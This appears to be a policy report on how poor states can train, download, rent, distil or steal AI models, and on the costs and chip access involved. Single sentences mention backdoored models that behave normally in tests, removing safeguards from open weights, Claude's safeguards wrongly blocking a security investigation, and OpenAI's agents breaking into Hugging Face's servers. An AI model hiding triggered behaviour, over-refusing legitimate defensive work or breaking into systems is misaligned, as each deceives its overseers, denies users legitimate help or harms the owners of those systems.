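Performance means a directly measurable result, such as a model's error rate on test data. More money buys more operations, which improve performance. Over time, *f_h* improves because chips get cheaper or faster, and *f_a* improves because researchers find better ways to train models.

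Suppose a developer needed $100 million last year to reach a certain performance. This year each operation costs less, and reaching the same performance takes fewer operations, so a developer could do it for less than $100 million. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. It allows developers who could not afford the original price to reach that performance.

A developer who still spends the full $100 million gets a better model than the same money bought last year. This is called the performance effect. It applies to every budget, so the developer with the largest budget stays ahead. By the time a poorer developer can afford to train a model as good as last year's best, the leader has trained a better one.

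A formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, makes it possible to estimate the size of that lead. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, stands at 1.60 on the scale and its GPT-5, from 2025, at 2.65. They assume that capability *C* depends on the number of training operations *F* like this:

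*C = k ln F + a*

The term *a* stands for the quality of the algorithms at the time, and *k* for how much extra compute helps. If two developers have equally good algorithms, *a* cancels out, and the gap between them is *k* times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their compute. Ho and colleagues estimate *k* at about 0.168, so a state with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be 0.168 × ln 100, or about 0.77, behind. That is roughly three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Better algorithms do not shrink this gap, because both sides get them.

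The gap grows if only the leader's budget grows. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 a year, and that better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3. A state with a flat budget would gain only the 0.3 and fall another 0.25 behind each year. These figures are rough, because the estimate of *k* comes from just three model families, all made by Meta, and ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 among them.

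Followers may also get worse algorithms than leaders. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 four years later. Pilz and colleagues expect new methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. A state with few AI engineers, and no laboratory they want to join, would have trouble learning the methods in these ways. It would also struggle to invent them itself. The largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and test, according to the survey in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

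### Where followers can catch up

The leader's advantage shrinks once better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of classifiers that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A developer with a thousand times the money can hardly do any better, while the access effect keeps lowering the price, so more followers reach the same accuracy ceiling. Face recognition was close to its own ceiling by 2023, with error rates as low as 1 in 1,000 on a standard test.

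Sometimes the task limits how much a better model can help. A machine that responds to a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words. A filter that already catches most harmful phrases improves only slightly with a better language model.

Many narrow models also need very little compute. The first version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of the total for OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from the same period. On rented H100s running at a quarter of their maximum speed, that training would take about 110 chip-hours and cost less than $300. DeepMind's scientists and their earlier experiments cost far more, so a state attempting something comparable would run short of people long before chips.

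Competition can make a better model valuable even for tasks that would otherwise have a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that in contests such as algorithmic trading or a lawsuit, even a small lead over an opponent can bring most of the reward. The same applies to some military uses, such as spotting vehicles that an enemy has used a better model to disguise.

### How fast the price falls

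Image classifiers are the clearest historical example of falling training costs. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The number of operations needed halved every nine months, and the computing power that a dollar bought doubled about every two years. Together, these two trends would reduce the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, close to the actual rate.

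Language models are harder to measure, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of 1.3 a year for cheaper hardware and 3 a year for better algorithms. At that rate of algorithmic improvement, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 a year for algorithms. Both rely on research from 2024, which does not cover the newer models that work through a problem step by step before answering.

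Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The factor is about 9 when they look only at the models with the most efficient algorithms.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly followers reduce the compute needed to repeat what a leader has already done. For each of a series of scores on a composite index of ten benchmarks, the author fitted a trend line to the models that had reached that score with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median trend line and by nearly 60 on a weighted average. The author forecasts a factor of 20 for the next year, with a range from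 2 to 200.

Each of these lines passes through very few models. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* shows results for single scores ranging from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. A critic in the comments argued that two wasteful early models, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had driven the result. The author removed both, which lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections still stand. Newer models may owe some of their scores to training for the benchmarks, and models that reason step by step move part of the computation from training to inference. The critic still agreed that 3× a year is too low for catching up.

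Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the whole literature and estimates a factor of about 10, with a range of 2 to 50. It attributes much of the gain to better training data, including data generated by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The faster rates therefore partly reflect how much followers borrow from stronger models, and a state that trained a model entirely alone should expect a slower rate.

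Small budgets may also benefit less from new training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains from these methods grow with the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only twentyfold in a decade, less than hardware did, whereas an earlier study put the total gain at 22,000-fold. This is probably a bigger problem for a university laboratory than for a ministry, since even $5 million buys around 2 × 10²⁴ operations. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and nobody has tested the pattern at the scale of a national project.

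How long a state would have to wait depends heavily on the choice of rate. If a final training run costs $100 million today and a state can spend $5 million, about the price of one Bayraktar TB2 drone, the cost has to fall by a factor of 20. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, that takes ln 20 / ln *r* years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months until the run costs $5 million | Months if hardware also gets 1.3 times cheaper each year |
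|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33 | 26 |
| 6 times | 20 | 18 |
| 16 times | 13 | 12 |

Even at the slowest rate, the state would wait less than three years. But the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and if that continued, they would be about 80 times bigger after 33 months and about 6 times bigger after 13. The state would have an old frontier model, far behind the current one. That might not matter for a task where a better model adds little.

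### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In early 2025, many people concluded that training a frontier model had already become affordable for technologically weak states. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released V3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones on many benchmarks, and its technical report gave a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for just under two months, and calculated the cost by multiplying the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

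The figure is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training a later model in the same series, V3.2-Exp, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Denain and Wu assume that such chips run at 15–35% of their maximum speed and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, training V3.2-Exp would have cost between $5 million and $21 million, so V3's price is at the low end of what one would expect from efficient engineers.

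DeepSeek's report also stated that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments. The sum does not cover salaries, data or the purchase of a cluster either. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had reportedly bought about 10,000 older Nvidia chips before US export controls stopped their sale to China in 2022, and its engineers had years of practice on them. The report on V3 lists about 200 contributors.

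Two other Chinese developers had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong, which gives a better idea of the full cost. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's total and 12.3% of Z.ai's, or around $30 million at each company. If DeepSeek's final run was a similar share of its research compute, V3 required between about $25 million and $45 million of compute, excluding salaries.

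A follower should be able to skip some of the experiments, since it can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu do not draw a firm conclusion from three companies. MiniMax may also have had help from Claude, since Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with the model without permission in order to distil them.

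A few million dollars can pay for a strong model's final training run if the state already has a team that knows what to train. Both companies could recruit from China's large supply of AI engineers, but a technologically weak state would have to hire most of its team abroad.

### What national projects do

Governments that train from scratch have mostly aimed well below the frontier. The United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023 after about 7 million chip-hours of training on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. At typical prices for that older chip, the final run probably cost around $10 million. It took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per model weight for each token of training text. Epoch AI estimates the same total for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, a far more capable model released two years later, which gives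 some idea of how much improved methods and data can add without more compute.

Saudi Arabia's state oil company went further with its Metabrain model. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, but rates that estimate as imprecise. That much compute would cost about $25 million on H100s at $2 an hour each, running at a quarter of their maximum speed. Grok 4 used about 45 times as much compute. Saudi Arabia could afford a $490 million run, so money alone does not explain the difference.

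Countries with much stronger universities have ended up in the same range. Switzerland's Apertus, a fully public model from 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That works out to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $14 million at the same prices. Its developers had access to a national supercomputer with thousands of modern chips. India, which has many engineers but few AI chips, promised the start-up Sarvam about 4,000 H100s for six months, which would cost roughly $35 million to rent.

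There can be good reasons for these projects other than matching the frontier. Apertus's developers published their training data and methods, and a government may want a model that handles the country's languages well or a group of engineers who have trained one before. But for most practical tasks, a ministry could get a stronger model by downloading one.

That is why many "national" models are adaptations of foreign ones. Singapore set aside S$70 million (about $52 million) to develop language models for South-East Asia. Its engineers trained the first small versions from scratch, but built later ones on open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The Emirates' K2 Think, released in 2025, is also built on an Alibaba model.

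The two approaches can be hard to tell apart. South Korea required the entrants in its national model competition to build their own models, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's leading internet company, after finding that Naver had reused part of an Alibaba model. Naver had trained much of its system itself and was one of the stronger entrants by most technical standards.

A poor state can readily afford a national model only by adapting an existing one. Chile's national AI centre and its partners across Latin America launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 on a reported budget of about $550,000. The budget could be that small because they started from Llama, which Meta had already paid to train.

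## Which trained models can a state download, rent or copy?

Latam-GPT's developers built on Meta's Llama, but the strongest downloadable models no longer come from Meta, which has kept the weights of its newer Muse Spark private. Since 2025 the best open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. By late 2026 a government with no AI laboratory could download a model that was probably better than any model available anywhere a year earlier.

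The best known is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. In mid-July K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a set of difficult tests, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed the top American models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

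A state has several alternatives to K3. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was the most used model in October on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models. Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax and the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo) also publish weights. Outside China, the French company Mistral has published weights since 2023, and OpenAI and Google publish them for some smaller models.

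These models can do practical work as well as score well on tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued that GLM-5.3 and K3 can handle many of the programming and multi-step tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. They added that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it is consistent with the rise in test scores since then.

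### How far the open models trail

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and counted the days back to the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better.

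The result depends on what "clearly better" means. The researchers repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous rule. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew to six months.

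Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows the difference. It scored 151.6, which was higher than GPT-5, released eight months earlier. It scored lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old and scored 153.5, but K2.6's score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so a statistical tie between those two is quite possible.

Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated an average lag of three months since the start of 2023. The gap may have widened slightly, but a one-month change is small given how much the estimate depends on the choice of rule.

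#### Why the true gap may be larger

Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers have never seen, and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch AI's figure would make the lag nearly eight months. The correction may be too large, because people who run private tests often use an outside company to host the open-weight model, and a poorly configured host can make the model look worse than it is.

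Epoch AI's index also leaves out models that closed laboratories have not released widely enough for others to test. Anthropic, for example, released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for defensive security work. A state that can neither download nor rent such a model may be further behind the real frontier than the index shows.

Estimates for other tests, several of them listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, mostly fall between four and eight months.

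| Test | Date of estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, where a statistical tie counts as catching up | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same index, where the open-weight model must score higher | January–May 2026 | 6 months |
| Understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

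A lag of only a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after that model appeared. Both scored about 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. That gap would matter to an intelligence service whose rival uses Fable 5, but not to a tax office choosing a model to sort letters.

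#### When a frontier capability fits on one chip

K3 is far too large to run on a personal computer, so a state needs a server full of specialised chips. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. It had listed no newer estimate of this kind by late November 2026.

Consumer hardware has improved since then. The Atlantic Council described more than thirty laptops, due in autumn 2026, with an Nvidia chip and up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run AI models of about 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model of that size, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as o3-mini, a closed model that OpenAI released in January 2025. With such a laptop, a district hospital or an army brigade could use, without an internet connection, a model about as capable as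 one that needed a data centre less than two years earlier.

### What a state gets with the weights

Keeping data in the country matters because the provider of a closed model holds a record of its users' activity, which others may obtain. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. A foreign ministry using a closed model would have good reason to worry that a similar order, possibly a secret one, could cover its own conversations.

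The risk of losing access to a hosted model became real in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities. According to Lawfare, it was the first time the United States had applied such controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The department later reversed the decision. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model any organisation could download and run regardless of borders. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen.

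*Let's make China work for us, securely*, in the Hindustan Times, argued that a Chinese model running on Indian chips could leave India less dependent than an American model accessed through a foreign company's service. It compared the Chinese developer to the author of a textbook, who has no part in what happens when somebody reads it.

Comparing a model to a textbook works well for access but less well for trust, because nobody can check a model's weights line by line as a reader can check a textbook's claims. A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests but give subtly wrong answers when it meets a particular trigger. The same authors point out that this risk applies to closed models too. Still, a state with few AI engineers would struggle to find such a flaw, and it may be using the model because it lacks people who could do the work.

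The state's engineers can fine-tune the weights on court judgments, crop reports or military terms and keep the adapted version. They can also remove the model's safeguards, or use a version that someone else has already removed them from. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" for this reason.

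Removing safeguards can help defenders as well as attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude. Claude's safeguards misclassified the investigation as another attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A national cyber-defence team could have the same problem, with less chance of getting the provider to make an exception.

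Some licences limit how a model can be used. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but Moonshot requires large companies that host K3 for others to negotiate a separate agreement. A ministry running K3 for its own staff would presumably not need one, although a national cloud company might have to pay.

#### What the download leaves out

Developers usually keep the training data and code private (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026), so a state cannot easily find out what its model was trained on or repeat the training with better texts.

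A ministry that downloads K3 will have an outdated model within a year, and only the developer decides whether to release a free successor. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that countries come to depend on Chinese laboratories more for the next release than for the weights they already have.

A free download also doesn't include staff to install the model or support when it fails. Companies sell this help under service contracts, so a state that uses it pays even when the model is free.

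Trained models also work less well in languages with little digital text. Fine-tuning can improve the results, but someone has to collect the text first. A government that wants an assistant for farmers who speak a small regional language may have to pay for months of recording and transcription before even the best free model is of much use to them.

### Who else builds on foreign weights

Japan, like Singapore and the Emirates, builds on foreign models. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, then Japan's largest model, with some funding from Geniac, the government's AI programme. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Abeja, another Japanese company with Geniac funding, built a model on Qwen. Qwen is also the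 base for a version of Sea-Lion, Singapore's family of language models.

Japan has excellent universities, a chip industry and plenty of money. If its companies see little point in training everything themselves, a poor state has even less reason to try. But a model built on a download can be behind newer ones by the time it launches. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024, fifteen months before Rakuten's launch, and stronger open-weight models had appeared in the meantime. Rakuten's additional training may have made up some of the difference, particularly in Japanese.

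Sharma notes that South-East Asian developers have used both American and Chinese models as starting points so that neither country can hold them back. This works as long as switching is easy. A team that has fine-tuned one model can usually repeat the work on another if it has kept its data and its engineers. The larger danger is that a government builds up years of software and training around one supplier's products, and switching becomes impractical.

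Political pressure can affect how a state uses a model even when the model is free. In 2025 Malaysia's government announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The United States could not take back DeepSeek's weights, but it could influence how a government that wanted good relations used them.

### What it costs to rent

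Providers of hosted access usually charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

Suppose a ministry processes 10,000 documents a day at 2,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. It would pay $400 a day at $20 per million tokens, and $1.40 a day at $0.07 per million. At the lower price, the model would cost less than the wage of the clerk who checks its work, even in a very poor country.

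The newest models cost far more to use than models that only match older performance, and those that reason step by step use many more tokens for each answer. Competition from open-weight models puts pressure on these prices too. Epoch AI noted in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the price. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, GLM-5.2 costs roughly a fifth as much as leading American models and performs within one percentage point of them. R Street was arguing against restrictions on open models. Its price claim is more believable than its performance claim, which must refer to a favourable test, since GLM-5.2 scored nine points below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index.

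Closed providers monitor customers and cut some of them off. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported users who had employed Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A government that wants to keep its military planning private, or that expects sanctions, faces the same monitoring and the same risk of losing its account.

A customer that rents an open-weight model can move to another host if it loses one, because several cloud companies can offer the same model. Z.ai, for example, already offers its own model through Amazon's cloud. The host can still see the customer's data unless the contract and the technical set-up prevent it.

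Renting is probably the cheapest way for a poor government on good terms with the United States or China to use a strong model, and the government can keep an open-weight model as a fallback. A downloaded model is worth more to a government that fears losing access to rented ones, if it has somewhere to run the model.

### Distillation and theft

Some of the best free models may get part of their ability from closed ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and attributed most of the exchanges with Claude to MiniMax. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* reported that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot easily check the claims because those companies' training data is private.

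The dispute returned after K3's release. In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed a joint letter opposing broad restrictions on open weights, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*, the signatories rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material. They described distillation as an ordinary technique that every major laboratory uses, and wanted specific laws and contracts to deal with any real misappropriation. OpenAI also signed, despite its own complaint about DeepSeek.

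The signatories are right that distillation is common and often legal, but a company may still have broken its contract with Anthropic or disguised its accounts to do it. Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation contributed to their models. A developer using distillation still needs a capable student model, large amounts of compute and engineers who can tell good training examples from bad ones.

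A technologically weak state has few engineers. It could perhaps distil a narrow skill from a rented model into a small one, but the provider may notice the unusual traffic and close the state's accounts. Distilling a strong general model would use scarce engineers to build something the state could download for free.

A state gets more by stealing a model, because it then has the whole model. The weights are a valuable file that companies have to protect, and they are easy to carry. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

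*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, proposes five levels of that protection, defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop: amateurs at the first level, criminal gangs and insiders at the third, and the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth. Most technologically weak states would struggle to steal a model from a company at the third level. A state such as North Korea, which is poor but has skilled hackers, might not, and any state might bribe an employee.

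A state that steals a model still needs enough chips to run it and gets no later versions. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, the theft gives the state about that long a lead over a neighbour that waits for the next free release. Four months can matter in a war or when the closed model has unusual abilities, but for most government work that lead hardly justifies the cost of the operation or the anger of the country whose company lost the model.

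A weak state gains far more from copying if somebody else does it and publishes the result. MiniMax and Moonshot both publish their models' weights. If Anthropic's accusations are correct, every organisation that downloads these models gets some of Claude's ability, without the effort of copying Claude and with little of the legal risk. The same can happen after a leak. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved researchers.

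Intelligence services have little reason to publish the models they steal, since publication would reveal the theft and give away the advantage. A technologically weak state is therefore more likely to get a model from companies that want customers, or from individuals who leak models, than from a friendly government's spies.

### Will the free models keep coming?

Chinese companies publish weights largely because it is good business. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud, and its AI revenue helps justify spending about $17 billion a year on new infrastructure. Moonshot sells access to K3 on its own servers, and Sharma reports that revenue from these sales has tripled since the model's release. Publishing weights has also helped Chinese companies win the trust of foreign buyers who might otherwise avoid them.

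The Chinese government has its own reasons to support the release of open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe the practice as a response to a shortage of compute, which leading Chinese AI founders believe leaves China roughly two years behind the United States. Popular open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to design their chips around. When DeepSeek released its newest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day.

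Diplomacy has become part of this effort. On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced K3, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with the United Nations secretary-general present. The next day President Xi Jinping encouraged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and promised to help developing countries build AI capacity. Huawei has separately pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. It has opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model there.

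#### The lesson of the telephone networks

Sharma compares these offers to China's earlier sales of telecommunications equipment. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit for a national network, which no Western lender would match. Ethiopia accepted, and its mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia awarded the contracts without competition and lost so much bargaining power that it later divided the next stage between ZTE and Huawei.

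A model is much easier to replace than a telephone network, because nobody has to dig up cables and a downloaded copy works without its maker's help. Sharma accepts this and calls today's dependence on Chinese models shallow, because a ministry could move its work to an American model within months. The comparison with a telephone network fits better where China also supplies the chips, the cloud and the engineers' training. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) urged policymakers to examine closely how organisations use Chinese models before acting. That advice is sensible here, since it is hard to tell from download counts whether a government could switch.

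#### China's draft export rules

The interests that led Beijing to encourage open weights may now lead it to restrict them. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by banning their publication. On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports.

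Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as performance or number of uses.

According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the compute threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, were above the size threshold, and companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai seemed likely to cross it with their next releases. The ranking condition is the vaguest and could cover almost any successful model, because rankings differ and the ministries did not specify which one applies.

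The draft would ban a few exports outright, including AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure and models trained on the most sensitive category of Chinese data.

The rules may be mild for most open models. Anything already public would be exempt, so K3 would stay available. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and online services, and run lighter versions on their own devices. Companies that publish weights would get an "automatic licence", which a ministry spokesperson suggested would be immediate. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, expects open releases to continue and Beijing to monitor them more than obstruct them. But he notes that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences, and that those for goods usually take ten working days. He adds that officials could later use the system to delay or block releases.

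A requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. The rest was still a proposal when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it on 3 December. The state-run newspaper Global Times insisted in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* that the vast majority of AI technologies would remain free to export, and repeated China's offer of support to developing countries.

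Some companies have already become more careful. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that in November Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. Alibaba's release was at least a step back from July, when it promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max. It does not prove a new policy, since Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025.

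The think tank CNAS, in a commentary entitled *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, described the October draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. The shift is not yet certain. China has a strong commercial interest in keeping foreign users, and its companies cannot easily win them with closed models while American models are better. But China exported gallium, germanium and rare-earth technology freely until it decided that they were strategically important, and its models will look more like those exports as they approach the frontier.

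If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, states would keep what they had already downloaded but would have weaker replacements. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, was about sixteen months behind the closed frontier by May 2026, judging by its score on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemma 4 is newer but has only 31 billion parameters. American companies could publish stronger models, but Sharma observes that most of them treat open weights as a side project. Nvidia is a partial exception, since it profits whenever a government buys its chips to run any company's model.

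## How much computing power can a technologically weak state get, and what do chip controls prevent?

A government that downloads a model needs chips to run it. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* argued that this is why most people will never experience Kimi K3's best abilities. A state can buy chips, rent them in a data centre abroad or accept an offer of computing power from the United States or China. American export rules restrict buying and renting for some countries.

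### Where the chips are

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), University of Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins mapped where the largest cloud companies have data centres and which AI chips customers could rent there. Countries in what they called the Compute North have chips suited to training large models, while those in the Compute South have older or weaker chips, useful mostly for inference. A large majority of countries are in the Compute Desert, with no AI chips for rent.

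In a 2025 follow-up study, the same researchers found that the AI chips available for public rent were located in only a little over thirty countries. American and Chinese companies ran most of the data centres that held them, so a country can have AI chips within its borders and still depend on foreigners for access.

These maps leave out clusters owned by governments, oil companies and universities, so they make the Gulf states look weaker than they are. For some purposes, a country labelled a "desert" is also less disadvantaged than the label suggests. A ministry can send its questions to a data centre two countries away and wait only a fraction of a second longer for the answers. But it gives up legal control over its data, and it loses service if the connection or the contract fails.

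Chips in a country may also serve foreign users. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips in the early 2020s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips themselves. Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, reported that Chinese developers at the cutting edge relied on this arrangement. A count of imported chips would therefore overstate the computing power available to Malaysian ministries and companies.

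### What a chip costs to rent, buy and power

Renting one Nvidia H100 chip for a year costs about $17,500 at the usual rate of about $2 an hour. One chip can run a useful model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which takes up a little over 60 gigabytes at four bits per weight and so fits in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

Buying costs more at the start. In *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, published on a Japanese technology site, Raymond (2026) estimated that running K3 at a practical speed would take 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips and cost 100 to 200 million yen (roughly $650,000 to $1.3 million), or about $55,000 to $80,000 per chip, including its share of the servers. The headline of a Chinese article, *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026), put the minimum at 2 million, presumably yuan, or a little under $300,000. The lower figure may be for cheaper hardware or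 a slower service.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so two would draw about 20 kilowatts, or perhaps 28 with cooling. Over a year, they would use about 245 megawatt-hours, which would cost $37,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. In many poor countries, getting reliable power is harder than paying for it. A ministry whose grid fails every afternoon needs batteries and a generator, and must keep the server room cool during the outage.

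Servers that run one large model together need special high-speed links between them, because their chips exchange data constantly. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, includes such links in its instructions for set-ups with several servers. The connection to the outside world can be much slower, because text takes up little space. Even the K3 model's weights would download in about a day and a half over an ordinary 100-megabit line.

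### Running Kimi K3

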